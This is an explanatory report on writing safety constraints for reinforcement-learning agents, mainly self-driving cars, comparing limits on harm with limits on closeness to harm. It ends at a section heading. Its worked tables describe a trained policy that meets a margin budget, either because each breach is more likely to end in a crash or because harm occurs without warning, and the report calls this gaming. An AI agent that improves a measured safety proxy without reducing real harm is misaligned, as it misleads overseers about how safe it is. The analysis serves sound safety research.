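# Constraining AI Agents by Closeness to Harm: Safety Margins and Near Misses as Substitutes for Outcomes

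## Two ways to write a safety constraint

A safety constraint limits the harm an automated agent may do, or the risk of harm it may take, while carrying out its task. The agent may be a self-driving car, an aircraft's collision-avoidance system or a program that runs commands on someone's computer. Its designers can write the limit in two ways. An outcome constraint limits the harm itself, for instance collisions per million kilometres. A margin constraint limits how often, or how far, the agent's measured distance from harm falls below a set threshold. Designers measure this distance, called the margin, in metres or seconds on the road, and in software sometimes by the number of steps or checks the agent has not yet skipped. Cars come too close far more often than they crash, so a margin constraint gives a learning agent much more to learn from. But it protects people only if closeness still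 predicts harm after the agent has learned to avoid closeness.

In *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car to merge from a slip road onto a busy motorway, where it has to be bold enough to get in without hitting anyone. A safety rule for this car could limit collisions to at most one in 100,000 merges, or it could limit the time the car spends too close to another vehicle to an average of at most 0.1 seconds per merge. The mathematics behind the two rules is nearly the same.

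### The constrained decision problem

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step t the car observes a state sₜ (the positions and speeds around it), takes an action aₜ (accelerate, brake, change lane) and receives a number, the reward, which is high when it merges promptly. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy, written π, and training consists of changing π. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number at each step, the cost c(sₜ, aₜ), and a budget d for the total. The problem is then to

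maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where R(π) is the expected total reward under the policy and C(π) is the expected total cost:

C(π) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ·c(s₁, a₁) + γ²·c(s₂, a₂) + … ].

E is the average over all the ways the traffic might unfold, and γ is a number at or just below 1. When γ is below 1, later costs get slightly less weight. Theorists call this a constrained Markov decision process, and the usual reference is Altman (1999). *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) used this framework to train neural-network policies with thousands of parameters, and the policies stayed approximately within their budgets.

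The older way to discourage crashes is to subtract a penalty from the reward. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a constrained learner looks for high reward only among policies that keep harm within a set limit, while a penalty lets enough reward make up for harm. Designers also have to choose the size of each penalty, and it is easy to choose odd values. In *Z-Merge* (2025), another study of motorway merging, the penalty for a collision is 1 point. The penalty for coming within 12 m of a car in the target lane is 12 divided by the distance in metres, so the formula gives 2 points for a 6 m gap, twice the penalty for a crash.

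Many constrained learners do use a penalty weight internally, but training sets it. *BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated cars at junctions, starts from the standard method, which maximises R(π) − λ(C(π) − d) and raises the multiplier λ whenever the constrained quantity C(π) exceeds its limit d. The designer chooses d, which has a plain meaning, and the algorithm adjusts λ.

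The budget applies to an average, so a policy can meet it and still take isolated unsafe actions, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) notes. Suppose one car spends 0.1 seconds too close in every merge, while another keeps well clear in 99 merges out of 100 and spends 10 seconds too close in the remaining one. Both average 0.1 seconds per merge. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an alternative that limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. In this example, that probability is 100% per merge for the first car and 1% for the second. This version is hard to solve directly, so most researchers approximate it.

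Now the two rules for the merging car can go into symbols:

- Outcome constraint: c = 1 if the car collides in this time step, and 0 otherwise.
- Margin constraint: c = the length of the time step if the margin is below the threshold, and 0 otherwise.

The reward and the training algorithm can stay the same. The only other difference is that the budget d is measured in collisions in one case and in seconds in the other.

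An engineer can also impose both constraints. Lian and colleagues give a penalty of 50 points for a collision and a separate, smaller and more frequent penalty that starts when a crash is less than 1.5 seconds away and grows as the time shrinks. Each penalty has its own limit. The limit for collisions with any one road user is 0.1 points, which allows about one collision in 500 runs, ignoring discounting. Training may not meet these limits. Their best policy still collided in 9% of its test runs, in a deliberately difficult scenario where a cyclist ran a red light and a car followed 1 m behind. Li and colleagues instead add the penalties for collisions, risky behaviour and unexpected decisions together under a single limit, so a crash counts the same as a series of risky moments with the same total.

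### Why anyone wants a substitute

Harm is rare, it comes late, and nobody may cause it in the real world just to learn from it. Traffic engineers faced these problems long before anyone trained a self-driving car. The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) uses the example of a group of American junctions without signals that averaged about four crashes a year each. To estimate one junction's crash rate to within about 20%, an engineer needs roughly 100 crashes, which would take 25 years to record, and traffic would change in that time. *Surrogate Measures of Safety* (2022), from the traffic safety group at LTH, the engineering faculty of Lund University in Sweden, adds that official records miss many accidents, that reports written afterwards leave out details, and that waiting for accidents to happen is unethical.

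The same problem is worse for a learning agent. If the merging car collides once in 100,000 attempts, the outcome cost is zero in the other 99,999, whether the car had ample room or barely avoided a collision. Simulated collisions injure no one, but they are still rare. Tomashevskiy based his cost on proximity because collisions were rare in his short simulated drives, while close approaches were common enough to measure.

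A surrogate is a frequent event that people measure in place of a rare harm because they think it predicts the harm. In road safety, the usual surrogate is the traffic conflict, an encounter that would end in a crash if neither road user changed course or speed. A Federal Highway Administration study found about 20,000 conflicts for every crash.

### Measuring closeness

Traffic researchers use "conflict" in two senses, which Johnsson and Laureshyn (2022), in *Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts*, trace to earlier work by Güttinger. In the first sense, a conflict is a dangerous situation that may still end in a crash, depending on whether somebody brakes or swerves in time. In the second, it is a situation that has already ended without a crash. LTH uses the second sense, defining a conflict as an event in which the road users avoided a collision but compromised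 a reasonable safety margin. Johnsson and Laureshyn call the case for predicting crashes from such events "quite shaky", since an event that has already ended safely can no longer become a crash. The difference matters for the sums below, so this report uses "breach" for any fall of the margin below the threshold, however it ends, and "near miss" for a breach that ends without harm.

The most common margin is time to collision (TTC), which Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, proposed as a unit of danger. It is the number of seconds left before impact if both road users keep their present speed and path. For one car behind another,

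TTC = gap ÷ closing speed.

A car 20 m behind another and gaining on it at 10 m/s has a time to collision (TTC) of 2 seconds. If the threshold is 1.5 seconds, the car is not yet in breach, but it will be in half a second if nobody brakes.

If the car is instead 2 m behind the other and both are doing 30 m/s (108 km/h), the closing speed is zero and the TTC is infinite. In practice, analysts give such pairs no TTC value. For example, *hia-gat* (2026), a study of motorway conflicts, computes TTC only when the rear car is gaining by more than half a foot per second. Yet if the front car brakes at 6 m/s², the 2 m are gone in about 0.8 seconds, before a driver with a one-second reaction time has touched the pedal. TTC does not capture this danger because it assumes that speeds will not change. For the same reason, the car tailgating at 1 m in Lian and colleagues' scenario adds nothing to their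 TTC-based cost while the two speeds match. Li and colleagues partly address this problem with a distance rule, which treats the target lane as occupied when a car in it is within 5 m and moving at nearly the same speed.

Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. If the front car's rear bumper clears the point where the slip road joins at 10.0 seconds and the merging car arrives there at 11.2, the PET is 1.2 seconds. *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (2023) notes that PET needs no assumption about speed, direction or whether a collision was coming. PET also reverses the ranking of the two examples above. The tailgating car reaches the joining point 0.07 seconds after the car in front has left it, while the car 20 m back, if it is doing 30 m/s and does not brake, reaches it after 0.67 seconds. But PET misses some near misses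 too, because a car that brakes to a halt just short of the spot never reaches it and so has no PET.

So whether an agent is "too close" depends on how closeness is measured, and two measures can give opposite results. Tomashevskiy added a filter that replaced a trained merging policy's riskier actions with safer ones. The collision rate, averaged over four traffic settings, fell from 11.2% to 1.2%. In the one setting for which he reports closeness, a proximity-risk score fell from 1.00 to 0.02, but the minimum distance to other vehicles also fell, from 25.4 to 19.8. Anyone using minimum distance as the surrogate would have concluded that the filter made the car more dangerous.

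### The sum that has to come out

Whatever ruler the designer picks, the harm divides into two parts, the harm that followed a recorded breach and the harm that did not:

expected harms = breaches × conversion rate + harms without warning.

The conversion rate is the average number of harms per breach. The product on the right is an old idea in traffic research. In 1982, Hauer wrote expected crashes as conflicts times a crash-to-conflict ratio, as Davis, Hourdos and Xiong recount in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*. Campbell (2008), in *Collision Surrogates*, presents a version in which a conflict occurs when a proximity measure T drops below a threshold T₀, and a collision occurs when T drops below zero. On that definition, every crash passes through a conflict first, so the product includes all crashes.

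The last term is needed because real measures miss some harms. A car that tailgates at matched speed and then hits the car in front when it brakes may cross the TTC threshold only in the last instant, too late to count as a warning, or between two readings of a slow sensor. Other harms go uncounted because nobody built a measure for them. For example, another Federal Highway Administration report on surrogate measures lists pedestrian and U-turn collisions among the types that its measures do not represent.

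The equation is true by definition, because the conversion rate is whatever makes the product right. It is useful for prediction only when its terms are stable. According to Davis and colleagues, *Research into the Validity of the Traffic Conflicts Technique* (Hauer and Garder, 1986) made the usefulness of the conversion rate depend on whether analysts can estimate it precisely enough and whether it is stable across places and times. For a learning agent, the rate must also be stable from one policy to the next.

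Here is what can happen if it is not. All figures are per million kilometres, and they are invented.

| | Breaches | Conversion rate | Harms without warning | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| After, as hoped | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0.1 |
| After, conversion rate rises | 100 | 1 in 100 | 0 | 1 |
| After, harm moves out of view | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | 1 |

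In the last three rows the car has cut its breaches by 90% and may be comfortably inside its budget. In two of them it is exactly as dangerous as before. (Improving the measured margin without lowering the expected harm is called gaming, whether or not anyone intends it.)

The third row does not require any single breach to become more dangerous. Suppose that 900 of the original 1,000 breaches were mild ones that never led to a crash, and that the other 100 each had a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. A car that learns to avoid only the mild ones, which are probably the easiest to avoid, would produce exactly the third row. Davis and colleagues give a small real example of how much breaches can differ in risk. They reconstructed five events in which a pair of cars braked hard on an American motorway without colliding, and estimated the chance of a crash in each if the rear driver had braked as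 people did in surprise-braking tests. The estimates were 0, 0, 0, 0.004 and 0.138. Removing the four mildest events would reduce the count by 80% but the expected number of crashes by only 3%. Five events are far too few to show how common this is.

The fourth row could occur if the car learned to follow 2 m behind another vehicle at the same speed, which would make its TTC infinite.

Davis and colleagues' theory also gives a reason to expect the conversion rate to change. In their model, a crash depends on the background conditions (speeds, gaps, reaction times) and on the evasive action, and the evasive action determines how many conflicts become crashes. An engineer can hope that human drivers will brake in much the same way next year, but a learning agent's evasive action comes from its policy, which training changes.

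A margin constraint directly affects only one term in the equation, the number of breaches. If the harms without warning stay fixed, a tenfold cut in breaches lowers the total only when the conversion rate rises less than tenfold. If those harms grow, the total may not fall even when the conversion rate is constant. The case for constraining the margin therefore depends on which of the three terms stay fixed when the policy changes, which is an empirical question.

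## Theory: what a penalty before the harm gains and costs

In theory, a designer who can penalize harm itself does not need a safety margin. An agent that learned perfectly from that penalty would also learn how close every situation is to harm, and no threshold in metres or seconds would be more accurate. The arguments for margins start from the ways real agents fall short of perfect learning.

### Closeness from a cost on harm alone

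Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, studied processes with error states, such as a chemical plant that may explode when its pressure gets too high. They defined the risk of a state as the probability that an agent starting there, and following a given policy, ends up in an error state. They then set a cost of 1 for ending in an error state and 0 for everything else, and proved that the expected total cost, without discounting, equals the risk:

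ρ(s, π) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

A run ends at its first error state, so its total cost is 1 if an error happens and 0 if it does not. The average total cost is therefore the probability of an error. The quantity ρ(s, π) is the cost-value of the state s.

The cost-value of a state is the average cost-value of the states that may follow it, so a cost on harm also raises the cost-value of the states that lead to harm. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a merging car in the state "nearly touching" crashes half the time, that "close" leads to "nearly touching" one time in ten, that "clear" leads to "close" one time in a hundred, and that the car otherwise gets away safely. The three cost-values are then 0.5, 0.05 and 0.0005, which rank the states by closeness to harm even though the designer wrote no rule about closeness. Cost-values also cover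 the tailgating car that time to collision (TTC) misses, because if the car in front might brake, some of the states that follow are crashes, whatever the closing speed is now.

The cost-value depends on the policy as well as the state. If training makes the car brake later, the cost-value of being 5 m behind another vehicle rises, even though a margin fixed at 5 m has not changed. When each run has at most one breach, the conversion rate is the average cost-value of the states in which breaches begin.

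A hand-set margin also cannot improve on the best policy under an outcome constraint. Let π* be the policy with the highest reward among all those that keep harm within the budget. A policy trained on a margin constraint can earn more reward than π* only by exceeding that budget. A margin can still help a learner find π* or a policy near it, but a perfect learner would find π* without it.

Discounting weakens the match between cost-value and risk. With a discount factor γ below 1, a crash that is sure to happen in T steps has a cost-value of γᵀ. For γ = 0.99, that is 0.37 at 100 steps and less than 0.01 at 500, although the probability of a crash is 1 in both cases.

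### How large a penalty on harm has to be

Many designers use a penalty instead of a budget and must choose its size. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) defines the "Minmax penalty" as the smallest penalty on unsafe states under which an optimal policy minimises the probability of reaching those states, whatever the task's rewards. The paper bounds this penalty using the environment's diameter (roughly, how long the agent may take to finish) and its controllability (how much the agent's choices can change the chance of an unsafe ending).

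A simple argument explains why these two properties matter. Suppose that rewards per step lie between 0 and R, that a run lasts at most D steps on average under any policy, and that two policies with different risks differ by a probability of at least C. The riskier policy can gain at most R × D in reward. If an unsafe ending costs p, the riskier policy also loses at least p × C in expected penalties. It is therefore the worse choice whenever

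p > R × D ÷ C.

With R = 1 and D = 100, a smallest difference of 1 in 100 gives a sufficient penalty of just over 10,000. If the agent's choices change the chance of a crash by as little as 1 in 100,000, the sufficient penalty is 10 million. A smaller penalty may be enough in a particular task, but Nangue Tasse and colleagues proved that estimating the smallest one accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. A follow-up, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), replaces the calculation with a rule of thumb. The penalty is the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far for any state.

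A policy that minimises the chance of harm may be of little use. If the merging car can avoid every crash by waiting at the end of the slip road until the run is over, a Minmax penalty makes waiting optimal. Anyone who will accept one collision in 100,000 merges needs a risk budget, and a fixed penalty is a poor way to enforce one. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the best policy within a small risk budget takes a rewarding but fatal action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the agent always takes that action, and with a penalty above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, every frequency from 0 to 100% scores the same, so the agent has no reason to choose 10%.

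Massiani and colleagues consider a budget of zero in a world without randomness. They show that if the time from the point of no return to the failure has an upper limit, some finite penalty makes the optimal policy both safe and as rewarding as any safe policy can be. Larger penalties work too, but even the smallest sufficient penalty may have to be large. In one of their examples, a robot drives on a shelf with a badly designed reward of −1 per second on most of the shelf and +1 per second while falling. A penalty applies when the robot hits the floor. With the agent's time horizon set to one second, their formula gives a minimum penalty of about 4 for a one-second fall, 39 for a three-second fall and 295 for a five-second fall. The minimum grows exponentially with the length of the fall because discounting shrinks the penalty during the fall.

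They conclude that if one state past the point of no return leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one. This supports penalising the robot for leaving the shelf rather than for hitting the floor. Every robot that leaves the shelf hits the floor, so the conversion rate is exactly 1 and there are no near misses. The argument therefore does not extend to penalising the robot for driving near the edge, where it may not fall.

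Penalties on states from which the agent can still recover may make failure harder to prevent. Massiani and colleagues also simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When the only reward was for reaching the target orbit, any failure penalty above zero met their condition for safety. When they added running penalties for using the thruster and for high speed, wherever the satellite was, they needed a failure penalty of 136 to meet it. Failure ends the run and stops the running penalties, so an agent has less to lose by failing when those penalties are heavy. A designer who penalises closeness to failure may therefore also need a larger penalty on failure itself.

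### What real learners miss

These results describe optimal policies, and an agent may never find one. A reasonable estimate of the crash rate needs about 100 crashes. At one crash in 100,000 merges, that would take 10 million merges, and the policy will have changed long before then. *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes a second difficulty. A cost of 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere provides no informative gradient, the signal a learning algorithm uses to find which small change would improve the policy.

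The backward spread of cost also takes time. In Q-learning, a common training method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step it moves the estimate towards a target:

y = r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next state).

In the simplest version, one crash changes the estimate only for the last state before it. The estimate for the state before that changes the next time the agent passes through, and so on. If the dangerous approach is 20 steps long, the agent may have to repeat it about 20 times before the first step looks bad. Replaying stored experience speeds this up, but the agent still needs crashes to learn from.

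An agent that has learned to avoid crashes may forget to do so. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) describes how this happens in a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate Q. Updating the network for one state also changes its estimates for others, whereas a table with one entry per state would keep the entry for a crash unchanged once the agent stopped crashing. The network usually trains on a buffer of recent experience. As the policy improves, crashes become rare in the buffer and then disappear from it. Updates for other states can then raise the estimates for crash states, and the policy can drift back towards them.

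Lipton and colleagues note that a larger penalty does not stop an agent from forgetting crashes, because the penalty is stored with the crash and is lost when the crash drops out of the replay buffer. They compare the result to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians occasionally to remember not to. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit on their theorem. Their proof requires that the values of doomed states have no effect on the values of safe ones, but in a neural network, updating the estimate for one also changes the estimate for the other. They leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network estimates the values.

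### Intrinsic fear, step by step

Lipton and colleagues propose a learned margin, called intrinsic fear, that measures distance from harm in time steps. They define a "danger state" as one from which the agent could reach a catastrophe in fewer than a set number of steps, and they train a second neural network, the fear model, to recognise such states.

1. The designer chooses a fear radius k, the number of steps before a catastrophe that count as dangerous, and a fear factor λ, the size of the penalty.
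2. When a run ends in a catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last k states into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer. If the car crashes at step 100 and k is 5, the last 5 states before the crash are dangerous and the first 95 are safe. The danger buffer never discards anything, which is practical because catastrophes are few.
3. The fear model F trains on batches that are half danger states, labelled 1, and half safe states, labelled 0. For any state it then gives a score between 0 and 1.
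4. The Q-network trains on a modified target, where s′ is the next state:

y = r + γ × (the highest Q available in s′) − λ × F(s′).

If s′ is itself a catastrophe, the target is r − λ. The fear factor starts at zero and rises to λ over the early part of training. Lipton and colleagues found that this made training more stable.

The danger buffer solves the forgetting problem because the fear model keeps training on old crashes after the Q-network's own buffer has dropped them. The method does not avoid harm during training, since the danger buffer is empty until the agent's first catastrophe.

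Lipton and colleagues describe F as the probability that a catastrophe will follow within k steps, but training on batches drawn half from the danger buffer and half from the safe buffer inflates it. Suppose the safe buffer holds 1,000 times as many states as the danger buffer, and a particular situation makes up 1% of each. Only about 1 in 1,000 of its occurrences came just before a catastrophe, yet it appears equally often under both labels in training, so its score is about 0.5. Fear scores can still rank states by danger, but a designer who reads them as probabilities will greatly overstate the risk.

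The fear radius also has to be large enough. Lipton and colleagues found that with a small radius, the fear model reacted only in states where the catastrophe was already inevitable, and the method did not seem to help. A useful radius includes states from which the agent can still escape, so the agent is penalized for some encounters that would have ended well.

### What the fear penalty can cost

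Paying for harmless encounters might push the agent away from a good policy. Theorem 1 of Lipton and colleagues limits how much reward it can lose this way. Let rewards per step lie between 0 and 1, and let η(π) be the average reward per step under policy π. Assume that F is perfect, so that it is 1 in the danger zone and 0 outside. The penalised average is then

η_F(π) = η(π) − λ × (the share of steps that π spends in the danger zone).

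Let π* be the best policy without the penalty and π′ the best policy with it. If π* spends at most a share ε of its steps in the danger zone, then

η(π*) ≥ η(π′) ≥ η_F(π′) ≥ η(π*) − λε.

The proof takes the inequalities one at a time:

- η(π*) ≥ η(π′), because π* has the highest unpenalised reward of all policies.
- η(π′) ≥ η_F(π′), because the penalty can only lower a policy's score.
- η_F(π′) ≥ η_F(π*), because π′ has the highest penalised score of all policies. And π* pays at most λε in penalties, so η_F(π*) ≥ η(π*) − λε.

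Put together, they show that π′ earns at most λε less than π*. Lipton and colleagues word ε as the probability that π* visits the danger zone, but the proof needs it to be a share of steps, because the penalty applies at every step. (With discounting, early steps count for more in that share.)

If λ = 0.5 and the best policy earns 0.8 per step while spending 1% of its steps in the danger zone, the agent can lose at most 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 per step, so it still earns at least 0.795. Some tasks, such as merging into dense traffic, require the agent to get close to harm. If the best policy for such a task also earns 0.8 per step but spends 40% of its steps in the zone, the loss can be as large as 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 per step, a quarter of the reward.

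This is an upper limit, and the actual loss depends on which other policies are available. In the second case, π* has a penalised score of 0.6. If another policy never enters the zone and earns 0.61, the agent switches to it and loses 0.19. If the best alternative earns only 0.59, the agent keeps π*, loses nothing, and still spends 40% of its time in the zone. So when a task requires closeness to harm, the same penalty may cause a large loss or have no effect.

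The theorem bounds lost reward but not harm. For example, two policies might both earn 0.8 per step. The first spends 1% of its steps in the danger zone, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing at each of those steps. The second spends only 0.5% of its steps there, but its chance of crashing at each one is 1 in 100. Their penalised scores are 0.795 and 0.7975, so the agent prefers the second. (The extra λ for the crash itself changes these scores by less than 0.0001.) The second policy loses no reward, as the theorem allows, but crashes five times as often. This is another case of the rising conversion rate, since the second policy has half as many breaches but ten times as many harms per breach.

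A second theorem in the same paper shows that the reward lost through the fear model's mistakes shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. Like the first theorem, it concerns only reward. Its proof also assumes that the examples are typical of the states the final policy visits, but the two buffers fill up with states from earlier, worse policies.

### Early warning without changing the best policy

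The fear penalty speeds up learning partly because it arrives early, but it reduces the agent's reward because it changes which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how a designer can add early signals, known as reward shaping, without changing the best policy. Careless shaping can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles near its starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

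To prevent this, Ng and colleagues give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward at each step

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains why this does not change the best policy. When the additions for a whole run are summed, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) remains. The agent does not choose its first state, so if the last potential is zero or discounting makes it vanish, the additions have the same total under every policy and the ranking of policies stays the same. A cyclist riding in circles loses on the far side of each circle the reward it gained on the near side.

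A near miss shows most clearly how this differs from an ordinary proximity penalty. In this example, the potential is 0 when the merging car is clear of others, −1 when it is close and −2 when very close, with no discounting. The table shows a car that approaches another vehicle and then backs off.

| Step | Shaping term | Per-step proximity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clear to close | −1 | −1 |
| Close to very close | −1 | −2 |
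| Very close to close | +1 | −1 |
| Close to clear | +1 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | −4 |

The shaping term lowers the car's reward as it approaches a hazard and restores it as the car moves away. The proximity penalty never restores the lost reward, so a policy with near misses scores lower than one without, even if neither ever crashes. This can change which policy is best.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual convention that the potential is zero wherever a run can end, including at a crash. A car that goes from clear to close, then to very close, and then crashes therefore receives shaping rewards of −1, −1 and +2, and the +2 cancels the two earlier penalties. The shaping term adds nothing to the total penalty for a crash, so the separate penalty on harm has to supply all of it.

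Suppose the designer breaks the convention and gives the crash a potential of −10, leaving every other ending at zero. The terms on the way to a crash are then −1, −1 and −8, which total −10, while a run that starts clear and ends safely still totals zero. This is equivalent to a penalty of 10 on the crash, with part of it applied early and cancelled if the agent escapes. An outcome penalty can therefore provide an early signal without adding a net penalty for near misses.

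According to Klassen, the ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, because it makes learning easy. For a cost on harm, the equivalent is the cost-value. The designer does not know the cost-value in advance, but can use a rough guess based on distance or time to collision (TTC) as the potential. A bad guess slows learning but does not change the best policy.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. *Robusta* (2021) restates it as saying that for any added term without this form, there is some environment and reward in which no policy that is optimal with the term is optimal without it. A proximity penalty can still be harmless in particular tasks. Lipton and colleagues note that if some best policy never enters the danger zone, the fear penalty does not reduce the task reward the agent can earn. But the designer has to know that such a policy exists, whereas shaping leaves the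 best policies unchanged in every task.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values include the potentials. For a learner that stores its Q-values in a table, shaping therefore only changes the starting values. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 for turning arbitrary extra rewards into shaping terms, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that it can change the optimal policy. They proposed reducing the extra reward to zero by the end of training. A designer could do the same with a proximity penalty, though a network prone to forgetting might then lose what it had learned from the penalty.

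The choice between the two depends on how much the designer trusts the cost assigned to harm. If that cost is correct, any change to the best policy is a loss, so shaping is the better tool. If the cost leaves out some harms, or if the agent's final policy will be far from optimal, the designer may want near misses to count against the agent.

### Margins computed from the dynamics

Engineers who know how a vehicle moves can calculate a safety margin without waiting for a crash. A car driving straight at a wall at 20 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by 8 m/s², needs 25 m to stop. If it brakes 26 m from the wall, it stops with 1 m to spare. At 24 m it can no longer stop in time, although it has not touched anything. Massiani and colleagues call the set of states from which an agent can avoid failure for all time the "viability kernel", and an agent that leaves this set will fail whatever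 it does next.

The TTC at the edge of the set varies with speed. For the car and the wall, it is the speed in m/s divided by 16, which gives 0.6 seconds at 10 m/s and 1.9 seconds at 30 m/s. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, the slow car is in breach while it still has more than twice the distance it needs to stop. The fast car first breaches the threshold 45 m from the wall, when it needs 56 m to stop, so the crash is already unavoidable.

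**Reachability.** Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for computing the set, named after the equation that engineers solve to find it. Let m(s) be the present distance from harm, negative once harm has happened. The value of a state is

V(s) = max over ways of acting ( min over all future times of m ).

V is the agent's smallest distance from harm during a run if it acts as well as possible. In the example, V is +1 m for the car 26 m from the wall and negative for the car at 24 m. Where V is positive, the agent can still avoid harm. The formula uses the worst moment of a run, whereas a constrained Markov decision process uses a sum, so a long safe stretch cannot make up for one bad second. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) uses the same worst-moment value in a learning method whose agent maximises reward where it can still avoid violations and focuses on recovery where it cannot.

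The guarantee assumes a correct model of the dynamics, full knowledge of the current state, and limits on disturbances such as wind or other drivers. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) explains that the standard calculation assumes the worst disturbance within those limits, which can make it far too cautious. For example, if any driver on a motorway might brake or swerve in the worst possible way at any moment, there may be no safe time to merge.

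The calculation also takes a lot of computation. A grid with 100 points for each of six variables has 10¹² points, and every further variable multiplies that by 100. A survey by Ganai and colleagues reports that engineers have used the grid method in practice with at most six variables. Describing five cars takes twenty, because each car has a position and a speed in two directions. Newer methods learn V from experience, and one in the survey handles 112 variables. But that method assumes there are no disturbances, and like the other learning methods it yields only an estimate of V, so its users still have to check whether the guarantee holds.

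**Barrier functions.** A control barrier function limits how fast the agent may use up its margin. The designer chooses a function h(s) that is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. In every state of the region there must be some action a that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −κ × h(s),

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that action and κ is a positive constant. (The general form replaces κ × h with any increasing function of h that is zero at zero.) If the agent always takes such an action, h never falls faster than exponential decay, h(t) ≥ h(0) × e^(−κt), so it never reaches zero.

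Suppose h is the distance to the wall minus 2 m, κ is 0.5 per second, and the controller can set the car's speed directly. The inequality then limits the speed to 0.5 × h. The car may do 10 m/s when h is 20 m and 1 m/s when h is 2 m, and it must stand still at h = 0. A real car cannot change speed instantly, so this h would not work for it. An h that also subtracts the stopping distance does work, because full braking then keeps h constant.

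Finding a valid h is the hard part. Massiani and colleagues note that designers usually pick a cautious region inside the viability kernel, and that not every such region works. Consider a rule that the car must stay at least 30 m from the wall and go no faster than 20 m/s. A car exactly 30 m away and approaching at 20 m/s can stop before the wall, because it needs only 25 m, but it cannot avoid coming closer than 30 m, so no action satisfies the inequality there. Enlarging a margin can therefore turn a rule the car can always obey into one it sometimes has to break. The guarantee also needs a correct model, as reachability does.

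Engineers can place either kind of margin in a filter that replaces unsafe actions and leaves the reward unchanged. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning Under Safety Filtering* proves that a sufficiently permissive filter does not reduce performance in the long run. The best safe policy never takes an action from which failure is unavoidable, so a filter that blocks only those actions never interferes with it. A filter that enforces a wider, hand-set margin may block actions that the best safe policy needs, so it has no such guarantee.

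### Learned safety critics

Without a model of the dynamics, an agent can estimate its risk from experience. A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the probability of later harm if the agent takes action a in state s. Geibel and Wysotzki's "state/action risk" is an early version. *Learning to be Safe* proposes training a critic in one set of tasks and environments and then using it to constrain the agent in new ones. An exact critic would give each action's cost-value, which is the ideal margin. But a real critic learns from a particular policy in particular environments, so its estimates are reliable only where that experience included enough harm and the new policy behaves like the old one.

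*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) proves the stronger result that a policy that stays within budget on a cost learned from human or automatic feedback also stays within budget on the true cost. An evaluator labels a short segment of driving unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state, and every state in the segment takes on that label. The algorithm treats a state as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. A truly unsafe state appears only in unsafe segments, so the algorithm always marks it. The algorithm also marks some safe states, typically ones that tend to occur near unsafe ones, which creates a margin that nobody designed. The learned cost is therefore never lower than the true cost. The proof assumes that the feedback covers every state and that the algorithm has learned from it perfectly.

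### What a margin budget guarantees about harm

The same reasoning applies to any margin that must be crossed before harm can occur. Suppose every collision comes after at least one second of being too close. If the merging car is too close for an average of 0.1 seconds per merge, it can collide in at most one merge in ten, because more collisions would push the average above 0.1 seconds. This limit holds for every policy, however the conversion rate changes.

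A guarantee of at most one collision in ten merges is very weak. To guarantee at most one in 100,000, the designer would have to cut the budget to 0.00001 seconds per merge, which allows one second of closeness in 100,000 merges. Breaches would then be as rare as the collisions they replace, and the margin was useful only because breaches were more frequent. With any looser budget, keeping collisions that rare depends on a low conversion rate.

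## Roadside studies: do places with more near misses have more crashes?

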